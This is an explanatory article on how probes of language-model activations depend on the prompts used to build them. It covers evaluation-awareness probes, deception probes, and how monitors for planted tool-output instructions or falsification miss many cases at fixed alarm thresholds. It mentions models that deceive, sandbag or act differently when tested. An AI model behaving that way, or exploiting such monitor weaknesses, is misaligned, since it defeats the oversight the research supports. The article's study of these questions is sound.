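# How readouts of a language model's internal states depend on the inputs used to collect activations

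## How is an internal state read from activations, and where do the inputs enter?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. As it processes text, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. Researchers try to infer from these values things that the model's output may not reveal, such as whether it treats a statement as true, whether its reply is deceptive, whether it has registered that someone is testing it, or whether something like fear or joy is shaping what it writes. Asking the model directly has two problems. A deceptive model could lie, and the question can bias the answer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) points out that asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test already brings up the subject of testing.

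Researchers can read a model's internal states from its activations, but a model has activations only while it is processing text. They must therefore first choose texts and run the model on them, and different texts can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token's residual stream as a running sum of its original vector and the output of every layer so far. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's stream into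 another's, so the vector at a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence before it.

An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token, here the running total at that point. Its length depends on the model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used vectors of 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in two larger Qwen models. A 100-token prompt run through an 80-layer model produces 8,000 such vectors, all unlabeled.

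Each vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much work on internal states assumes that a state corresponds to a direction in that space, so that a point further along the direction represents more of the state. Nguyen and colleagues rely on this assumption but cite evidence that some features do not fit it.

### How researchers build a readout

A readout is any procedure that turns activations into a statement or a score about a state of the model. It usually starts from a contrast set, which is two groups of texts meant to differ only in the state of interest. Nguyen and colleagues looked for awareness of being tested in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one of their contrast sets, both texts in a pair ask whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, and they differ only in whether the answer is yes or no. The researchers split the lettered options evenly between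 A and B so that the letter would not indicate the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead uses 16 pairs of prompts in which the task stays the same but its framing, the wording around it, changes. One framing suggests a real user, and the other mentions a benchmark or test.

The next choice is which vectors to keep. Nguyen and colleagues built a direction at each of 80 layers for each of six contrast sets and kept the best-scoring layer for each set. A pooling rule determines which tokens' activations to keep or average. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of a prompt. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took the vector at the closing punctuation mark of true and false statements. When they took the last word instead, the statements sometimes clustered by that word, so that those ending in "China" were grouped together whether true or false.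 In long prompts, averaging dilutes a short harmful passage, so Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, took the highest score over the tokens instead, which improved detection.

This leaves two clouds of points, one positive and one negative. The simplest summary of how they differ is the difference of their means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, which gives a direction from the centre of the negative cloud to the centre of the positive one. To score a new text, we scale this direction to length one and project the text's activation onto it by taking their dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products.

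The main alternative is a logistic probe, which computes w·x + b, where x is the activation, w a vector of weights and b an offset, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The weights also define a direction, but it often differs from the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark give a hypothetical case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the second feature, while the difference of means still points along the truth direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built their directions from means because a classifier's weights also cancel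 noise and need not point along the difference between the classes. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probe weights and mean-difference vectors pointed in clearly different directions but reached similar accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5%, on a three-way classification of failures in medical tasks.

Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine close to 0. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore far higher than expected by chance, even though the directions are still 60 degrees apart.

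Readout performance is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻), the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that negative cases tend to score higher. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the AUROC. The six directions that Nguyen and colleagues kept had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length alone. They chose the layers using the same texts on which they computed these AUROCs, which probably raises the values a little, whereas Tsatsos chose layers using only training prompts.

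### Two places where texts enter

The collection inputs are the texts that produce the two clouds of activations, and they determine the direction. The application inputs are the texts later scored with the finished readout. A poor choice of either can produce misleading results.

The spread from 0.642 to 0.829 shows the effect of the collection inputs, since the model and the scoring texts stayed the same and only the contrast set and the layer chosen for it varied. The best of the six drew its collection inputs from the same dataset as the scoring texts, which may explain part of its lead. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, observes that the recipe doesn't specify which prompt should be used to announce an evaluation or what to contrast it with. In one evaluation framing, Noël tells the model that human supervisors are watching the session live. Noël contrasted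 this in turn with a private chat that nobody records, a routine request to a production service, and a step halfway through a job for a waiting user. All three are reasonable examples of ordinary use, but each differs from the supervised session in something besides testing, such as privacy or time pressure. The choice matters in practice because published studies that follow this recipe disagree on whether the score rises or falls with model size.

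Readouts can be less accurate when a direction is applied to inputs that differ from the texts used to find it. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). When tested on 2,474 prompts from other sources, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful.

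A common precaution is to train the readout on one set of texts and apply it to another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* does this by training on 16 pairs and scoring four separate datasets. This shows that the readout has not merely memorised its training texts, but it could still be tracking an unwanted difference that is present in all 16 pairs and also in the application inputs.

### An example with two dimensions

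Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first represents the state of interest, and the second represents the format of the text, which is 3 for multiple choice and 0 for plain prose. In contrast set A, the positive texts centre on (2,0) and the negative texts on (0,0). Set B has the same negative texts, but its positive texts also happen to be multiple-choice, so they centre on (2,3).

The differences of means are (2, 0) for direction A and (2, 3) for direction B. Their dot product is 4 and their lengths are 2 and 3.61, so the cosine of the angle between them is 4 / (2 × 3.61) = 0.55, and the angle is about 56 degrees. Scaled to length one, A is (1, 0) and B is (0.55, 0.83). Four kinds of text score as follows on the two directions.

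| Text | Activation | Score on direction A | Score on direction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state nor format | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| State only | (2,0) | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| Format only | (0,3) | 0 | 2.50 |
| Both | (2,3) | 2.00 | 3.61 |

If the clouds are tight, both directions perfectly separate fresh texts of set B's kind, so a held-out test on such texts would reveal no problem. But direction B can rank texts wrongly when the state no longer goes with the format. It gives 2.50 to a multiple-choice text without the state and only 1.11 to a plain text with it. On an application set with equal numbers of all four kinds of text, direction B still ranks three of the four positive–negative pairings correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.75, well inside the range reported for real probes.

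More texts like those in set B would only make the estimate of (2,3) more precise. Correcting for how points spread within each class can make the direction worse. Marks and Tegmark describe a version of the mean-difference probe that makes this correction, intended for new texts from the same source as the original ones. Its direction is Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance matrix. In set B, every positive text is multiple-choice and no negative text is, so format hardly varies within a class and the correction gives it extra weight. With a within-class variance of 1 along the state axis and 0.25 along the format axis, the direction becomes (2,12), which is almost entirely format.

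### Three claims a readout may support

The weakest claim is that the model represents the state at all. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) takes an AUROC of 1.000 to mean that the model's internal state encodes the distinction "without any ambiguity". That is fair if "the distinction" means the difference between the two groups of texts. But in the example, set B would give a perfect score whether the model represented the state, the format or both. Evidence that the model represents the state itself requires collection inputs in which only the state differs between the groups.

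A stronger claim is that one case, or one model, has more of the state than another. Nguyen and colleagues tentatively made such a claim when they reported that scripted conversations with deceptive actions tended to score as more test-like than honest ones. Direction B can get such comparisons wrong whenever the format differs between the cases. Comparing models is harder because a vector of 3,584 numbers and one of 5,120 are not in the same space. Researchers therefore build a new direction for each model and compare how well the two groups separate. Suppose a second model represents the state just as strongly but the format more weakly, so that set B's positive texts centre on (2,1). The distance between the class means falls from 3.61 to 2.24. If noise is equal in both models, a researcher using set B would conclude that the second model has less of the state, even though both have the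 same amount.

The third claim is that the level of the state exceeds a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues chose a threshold on one dataset and applied it to several deception benchmarks. It classified as test-like 100% of the prompts in a benchmark on insider trading, 94.2% in one on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and 37% in one called AI Liar. These percentages measure how often the state exceeds a fixed level only if a given score corresponds to the same level of the state on the new texts as on the old. A high AUROC does not establish this, because AUROC does not depend on absolute level.

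In monitoring, a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases at a given cut-off. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979 on recorded runs of a Gemini agent. At a cut-off that raised a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the positive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts, so the probe was not reading Gemini's own state. Gao monitored an agent for signs that it would obey instructions planted in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at a cut-off fixed beforehand for 5% false alarms. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and calls the test too small, but the two missing cases are unlikely to explain why the monitor caught none. The texts used to set the cut-off also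 matter. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that after a model update, a probe's rankings held but the false-alarm rate at its cut-off changed. Resetting the cut-off on harmless texts restored that rate only when the texts came from the same population as those used for validation.

In the two-dimensional example, it is clear that direction A tracks the state and direction B tracks a mix of state and format. This is harder to tell in a real model, where the axes are unlabelled and there is a plausible argument that each contrast set captures the state. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of probes that seem to find a model's final answer partway through its written reasoning, argues that a probe's accuracy applies only to a particular target at a particular position in the text. Noël likewise criticizes only the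 measuring procedure and leaves open whether models represent being tested. When two contrast sets give different results for the same model, the question is therefore what each one measures.

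## How much does a result change when only the wording of the prompts changes?

Published studies disagree about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, scored 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and found that scores rose with size. If that trend continued, the most capable future models would also be the hardest to test. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, scored 11 models and found no general rise. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. Across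 all 11 models, AUROC had a correlation of about −0.55 with the logarithm of model size.

Both studies scored the same 400 texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half are multiple-choice questions that resemble test items, and half are requests from real users. Noël used the same texts to find out whether the choice of prompts alone could produce either trend.

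### One method, opposite trends

Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use. They include the supervised session, private chat, production service and half-finished job already described, as well as a benchmark, a leaderboard and a certification. Pairing every evaluation framing with every ordinary-use framing gave 36 contrast sets. The task text inside the framings was byte-for-byte identical, so only the framings could make the directions differ.

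For each model and contrast set, Noël took the difference of means at every layer and used it as a direction for scoring the 400 texts. The final score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. A final score of 0.20 can mean an AUROC of 0.70 or 0.30, because a direction that ranks the texts backwards counts as much as one that ranks them correctly.

The main comparison covers four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives their scores for three of the 36 contrast sets. All three sets use the same evaluation framing, which includes the sentence "Supervisors are observing this session as it happens."

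| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task ("There is no grader in this loop") | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat ("talking privately with an ordinary person") | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the agent framing would report that awareness grows with model size, while one who chose the private chat would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 contrast sets, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive in 21 sets and negative in 15.

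A correlation over four points can easily be noise. To check whether the trends would reappear on other scoring texts, Noël split the 400 texts into random halves 20 times and recalculated the slope of score against size for each contrast set in each half. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for using only half the texts. The slope therefore depends much more on the framings than on which texts were in the scoring set. However, both halves used the same four models, so the check can't show that other models of the same sizes would give the same slopes.

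Noël also found that each of the six evaluation framings gave a positive trend with some ordinary-use framings and a negative trend with others. This is evidence against the sign being a fixed property of the models, but it doesn't show that the framings cause the sign, because the same pattern would appear about 83% of the time if each sign were a coin toss. The evidence that the framings cause the sign comes from the split halves.

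Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families. On six sizes of Qwen3, the correlations ran from −0.62 to nearly +1, and two thirds were positive. On four sizes of OLMo-2, they ran from −0.84 to nearly +1, and 83% were positive. A researcher who picked one contrast set at random would get the less common sign one time in three on Qwen3 and one time in six on OLMo-2. The OLMo-2 results suggest a rising trend, but 30 positive correlations out of 36 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 36 contrast sets are built from only six evaluation framings and six ordinary-use framings.

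### What the framings do and don't explain about the published dispute

The wording of the contrast set can't explain why the two published studies disagree, although Noël attributes the disagreement to the choice of prompt because both published correlations fall inside the range from −0.99 to +0.94. Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek built their directions from the same 203 question-and-answer pairs from Nguyen and colleagues, and both state that they left the pairs unmodified.

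Chaudhary and colleagues fitted one trend across Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1, whereas Manek looked at how scores changed within each of three families, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, may also matter. When Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three templates, the default gave a substantially higher score than the other two. Noël found that two of the released score files seem to have their layer and text axes swapped, and that the sign of the published trend depends on which orientation the authors intended.

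The shared contrast set also weakens Noël's answer to the objection that the 36 contrast sets give such a wide range only because Noël made them unusually varied. Noël says that two groups, each choosing one prompt independently, got values inside the range. But the two groups made the same choice, so their results can't show how much the wording varies from one researcher to another. Their 203 pairs also differ from Noël's framings in that only the answer changes within a pair.

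Noël's data are more useful for judging Chaudhary and colleagues' decision to leave the Qwen models out of their main analysis. They did so because small Qwen models scored unusually high, and they suspected contamination, meaning that the models had seen benchmark texts during training. Contamination is a property of the model, so it should raise the small models' scores whatever the framing. In Noël's data, however, the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones under only 18 of the 36 contrast sets. The cause of small models' high scores therefore can't be inferred from the scores alone. Manek tested for contamination directly and found no sign of simple memorisation. All 11 models predicted the 400 texts less well than a set of comparison texts, although Noël points out that the comparison mixes multiple-choice questions with free-form ones.

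The rising trend remains after a correction for layer selection. Picking the best of many layers inflates a score even when a direction carries no information. After Noël subtracted an estimate of this inflation, the correlation in Chaudhary and colleagues' data fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Manek's other main finding, that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow, has weaker support. When Noël resampled the texts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%.

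### How far the direction itself moves

Directions built from different framings differ a great deal. In Noël's tests on ten models from four families, two directions built from the same pair of framings but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of framings had a cosine of 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees), which is still far above chance.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain both numbers. Let t be the average activation of the task texts, and suppose that an evaluation framing adds a vector a to it and an ordinary-use framing adds a vector b. The difference of means is then

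(t + a) − (t + b) = a − b.

The task texts cancel out, leaving only the framings. In a real model, the cancellation is close but not exact. The direction from a single task text had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. A new framing, however, introduces a new a or b. Noël estimates that 27.3% of the variance in the directions is common to all the framings, 39.9% is specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% is specific to the ordinary-use framing.

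Researchers often rebuild a direction from half of their texts to see whether it stays the same. This check is misleading here, because each of Noël's 36 directions would pass it almost perfectly even though they differ from one another. The differences remained when Noël used only the last token, so they don't come from averaging over all the tokens, many of which belong to the framing. With the last token alone, directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of 0.35, compared with 0.98 for directions from the same pair.

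When the wording in a contrast set varies more, the result should depend less on any one wording, because it averages over many. In the set that Manek released, where the questions vary from pair to pair, the direction from a single pair had a cosine of only 0.138 by the same measure, while directions from two halves of the set had a cosine of 0.931. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of features that all the pairs share, such as a multiple-choice format.

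Two directions can have similar effects even when their cosine is low. Some evidence comes from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors made from the same data with different types of prompt. Their cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors tended to work well on the same datasets. Agreement was much more mixed on individual texts, where the effects of the vector from one prompt type often had a negative rank correlation with those of the others. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a vector made from one set of questions pointed in a different direction from the vectors made from other sets, but still changed the model's behaviour on one of those other sets.

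The cosine of 0.37 is therefore weaker evidence than the scores in the table above. Two directions 68 degrees apart could still rank models in the same order, although Noël's often rank them differently.

### Separating the model from the prompt

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), deals with measurements that depend on choices the researcher could have made differently. An essay mark, for example, depends on the student, the examiner and the topic. In this theory, the student is the object of measurement, and the examiner and the topic are called facets. If every examiner marks every student on every topic, the design is crossed, and a researcher can estimate how much of the variance in marks comes from each source.

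In Noël's study, the model is the object of measurement, and the facets are the pair of framings and the sample of scoring texts. A framing that adds 0.05 to every model's score leaves the ranking of the models unchanged, but one that raises some models' scores and lowers others' can change the ranking. Statisticians call this second effect an interaction between framing and model. The table of three contrast sets contains a clear interaction. The 7B model scores highest of the four with the agent framing and lowest with the production service. Its score differs by 0.087 between the two, whereas the four models' averages over the three sets lie within 0.030 of one another.

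The theory has two coefficients, one for ranking and one for absolute levels. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the standard definitions for a study in which language models rate patients. For the ranking coefficient, Eρ², only interactions that involve the patient count as error. For the absolute-level coefficient, Φ, effects that shift every patient's rating together, such as a generally harsh rater, also count as error, so Φ can never be higher than Eρ².

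For a study that averages each model's score over k pairs of framings and n samples of texts, Noël uses the formula

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mw/k + σ²mi/n + σ²res/(kn)).

Here σ²m is the variance between models after averaging over framings and texts, σ²mw is the interaction between model and framing (the w stands for "wrapper", Noël's word for a pair of framings), σ²mi is the interaction between model and text sample, and σ²res is the residual variance. Leaving aside shifts that affect all models equally, the result is the share of the variance in the averaged scores that reflects lasting differences between models. It lies between 0 and 1, and researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.80.

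Suppose that the four variances are 4, 8, 1 and 2.

| Pairs of framings (k) | Text samples (n) | Calculation | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 8 + 1 + 2) | 0.27 |
| 1 | 20 | 4 / (4 + 8 + 0.05 + 0.1) | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.2) | 0.67 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 / (4 + 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.01) | 0.82 |

Using twenty times as many texts barely raises the coefficient, because the largest source of error is the interaction between model and framing, which more texts don't reduce. With one pair of framings, even an unlimited number of texts can't raise the coefficient above 4/12, or 0.33. Using ten pairs of framings helps much more, but in this example the coefficient passes 0.80 only if the number of texts also increases.

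Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models account for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one pair of framings and one sample of texts, the generalizability coefficient Eρ² is 0.018 and the dependability coefficient Φ is 0.014. The interaction between model and framing is 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and text sample. Eρ² would therefore reach only 0.021 with unlimited texts and one pair of framings, but 0.541 with unlimited framings and Noël's texts.

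A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. Kendall's W measures how closely several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.066 for the 36 rankings of the four Qwen2.5 models. The median was 0.740 in simulated studies that had the same number of rankings and models, but in which the models did differ.

### How many framings would be enough?

Noël's estimate of how many framings are needed to bring Eρ² to 0.80 depends on how much the models really differ. With the differences measured on Qwen2.5, no number of framings would be enough unless the researcher also used more texts. If the four models differed as much as their published scores suggest, about nine pairs of framings would be enough. That assumption is generous, because the published scores span 0.102, while the models' averages over all 36 contrast sets span only 0.023. The published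 scores also come from a single contrast set, so some of their spread probably reflects that set. On OLMo-2, where the models differed more, Noël didn't need this assumption, and the formula gave ten.

A reliable ranking requires many more under a stricter analysis. The 36 contrast sets are combinations of only 12 framings, so treating them as independent exaggerates how much information they contain. For the full set of 36, ignoring this reuse would give an Eρ² of 0.629, while accounting for it gives 0.257. Scores also depend more on the evaluation framing than on the ordinary-use one. When Noël treated the two kinds of framing separately, a reliable ranking required 56 different evaluation framings.

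These counts apply to averaging the scores from separate directions. The formula doesn't give the reliability of a single direction built from nine framings. Research practice is still closer to building a single direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* averages its 16 pairs of prompts into one direction per layer and compares the result with the best-scoring random direction. That shows whether the direction beats chance, but not whether another 16 pairs would have ranked the models in the same order.

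The replications show how much the estimates vary between families.

| Models | Share of variance due to the model | Eρ² with one pair of framings and one text sample | Model–framing interaction relative to model–text interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (4 sizes) | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 times |
| Qwen3 (6 sizes) | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 times |
| OLMo-2 (4 sizes) | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 times |

The Qwen2.5 coefficient is slightly lower here than the 0.018 above because Noël recalculated it to match the other rows. In all three families, the interaction between model and framing is larger than the differences between models, and the coefficient for a single pair of framings is far below 0.80. The exact values vary by a factor of more than 20.

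The main weakness of these estimates is that they come from so few models. Four models give only three degrees of freedom, or independent comparisons, for estimating how much models differ. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from four values runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. The coefficient can be similarly uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a generalizability analysis of the safety of five models across four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model and manages its work). The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the measurement could be anywhere from useless to good.

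The choice of models matters too, since models that differ a lot are easier to rank. Noël first calculated a coefficient for comparing families with one pair of framings, using seven models from three families, and got 0.00002. Adding three models from a fourth family, SmolLM2, raised it to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher figure because all three SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so differences between families could not be separated from differences in size. The lower figure also calls for caution, because the estimated variance between families was zero in the seven-model analysis. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which applies the same kind of analysis to preferences models express in their answers, explains that when researchers get a variance estimate below zero and set it to zero, this means only that the design can't separate the effect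 from noise, and the effect may still exist.

There is therefore good evidence that one pair of framings is too few to rank these models by awareness of being tested, but much weaker evidence on whether a researcher needs nine, ten or 56. Noël's results concern comparisons between models, so they don't rule out using a single direction to compare texts within one model.

### Deception probes depend on the instructions too

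Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied the effect of wording within a single model, Gemma 2 9B. They gave it an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a factual statement as if the model had written it. The default instructions were "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "a deceptive person". Each statement was used with both instructions, and they trained a logistic probe to identify which instruction had come before it. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would not simply learn whether the statement was true.

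Researchers trained 2,000 probes while varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the rule for choosing tokens. They then tested the probes on honest and deceptive replies from three other datasets and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Source of variance in AUROC | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
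|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The two models differ greatly in size but agree closely, which suggests that the result isn't peculiar to one of them. The result also fits the way Noël's directions are calculated, since the facts appear on both sides of the contrast and largely cancel out, while the instructions differ.

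However, the share of variance that a choice explains depends on how widely the researchers varied it. On Gemma they tried only three layers but used 57 pairs of instructions in addition to the default. Those pairs also differ in more than wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 23 of them to cover specific behaviours. Sixteen of these cover types of deception, such as bluffs, hoaxes and white lies, and seven cover behaviours that aren't deceptive, such as jokes and role-play. The other 34 pairs express the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways. The 70.6% figure therefore combines the effect of requesting a different behaviour with the effect of rewording the same request.

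Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The variance figures alone don't establish this, because a probe that responded to role-play or the tone of the instructions could produce the same pattern. The researchers also found that the default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

They found that some instructions produce better probes than others, so a researcher with labelled examples of the relevant kind of deception can test several instruction pairs and keep the best. Noël found that different framings rank models differently. A researcher can't identify the correct framing in the same way, because there is no set of models whose true awareness is known, and so has to average over several framings.

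### When the prompt matters little

Other studies have found that prompts have only a small effect on what a probe can read from a model. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama models on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news articles by topic and answering multiple-choice questions. For each task they used ten minimal prompts and ten that explained what to do. The models' answers depended heavily on the prompt. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.6% with the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across prompts, and 57.0% with the fuller ones. But linear probes on the middle layers performed well with both kinds of prompt. They conclude that vague prompts cause trouble mainly in the last layers, where the model turns its internal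 representation into an answer.

In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) applied 26 templates to texts and ran them through three older, smaller models: BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The templates included relevant questions, questions about other tasks, the bare text and strings of random words such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?" Probe accuracy changed with the template, but not consistently, and random words sometimes helped more than a relevant question. On a related measure of how well toxic and harmless comments separate, BERT scored 96.8 with the bare text and 96.5 with random words. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy warn that larger models trained to follow instructions may respond differently.

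These findings are compatible with Noël's because the prompts play a different part. In both studies, the property that the probe looks for is in the text itself, such as whether a review is positive. The same prompt surrounds the positive and negative texts. If it adds the same vector c to every activation, the difference of means becomes

(μ⁺ + c) − (μ⁻ + c) = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

and the prompt has no effect on the direction. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy tested a case close to this. They computed the vector for the prompt separately and averaged it with the vector for the text, so that the prompt could only shift all the texts together, and the differences between prompts disappeared. In Noël's contrast sets, by contrast, the evaluation framing surrounds only one group of texts and the ordinary-use framing only the other, so the effect of the framings doesn't cancel out.

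Both studies also trained a new probe for every prompt. Their results therefore show that the information is available whichever prompt the researcher uses, but not that it lies along the same direction each time. Someone who builds a readout with one prompt and applies it with another would need the direction to stay the same.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares the directions found by probes trained to separate true from false statements, either with no instruction or with one of several differently worded instructions. The directions found with different instructions were very similar to one another, but most had a low cosine similarity with the direction found without an instruction. The same instruction surrounded both true and false statements, so the instruction must change how the model represents the truth of the statement, rather than only add a constant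 vector to the activations.

There is similar evidence from models that control robots. In *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the direction for each concept using several families of prompt templates. They compared directions for the same concept under different templates with directions for different concepts under the same template, and report that the concept mattered more than the template. Comparing directions for different concepts would also help in interpreting Noël's cosine of 0.37. If directions for unrelated states, built with the same method, had a cosine of 0.05, 0.37 would indicate a substantial shared component. If they also reached 0.37, there would be little sign that what the 36 directions share is awareness of being tested.

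The results on truth directions also suggest a narrower reading of Noël's study. Noël's leaderboard, certification and supervised-trial framings describe different situations, so a model might represent them differently for reasons other than wording. To find out how much of the variation comes from wording alone, a researcher would have to write several paraphrases of each framing and compare the variation within framings with the variation between them.

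## Is the readout tracking the state or the form of the text?

Prompts that test a model tend to be multiple-choice questions or tidy word problems, while real users write more loosely. If a contrast set takes its positive texts from benchmarks and its negative texts from real conversations, a readout can separate the two groups by format alone. Set B in the two-dimensional example has the same problem.

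*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), calls a feature of the text a template confound if it varies with the property of interest without being part of it. Reanalysing the data can't separate the two, because no text in the set has one without the other. Separating them requires writing texts that do, while holding everything else fixed. For awareness of being tested, that means writing test prompts in a casual format and user requests in a benchmark format.

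### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built both missing groups and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The usual test prompts came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, benchmarks of academic knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The usual user prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For user requests in a benchmark format, Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, telling it to keep the task and not mention an evaluation. The casual test prompts were opening turns from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue.

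The readout could also have separated the benchmark prompts from the ShareGPT messages by length, since their medians were 248 and 113 characters. Devbunova therefore sampled the ShareGPT messages to match the lengths of the benchmark prompts, which left 1,076 texts in each of these two groups.

One logistic probe was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual user messages, and a second was trained on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests, based on last-token activations at layer 24.

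| Prompts | Intended label | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening turns | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark items | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

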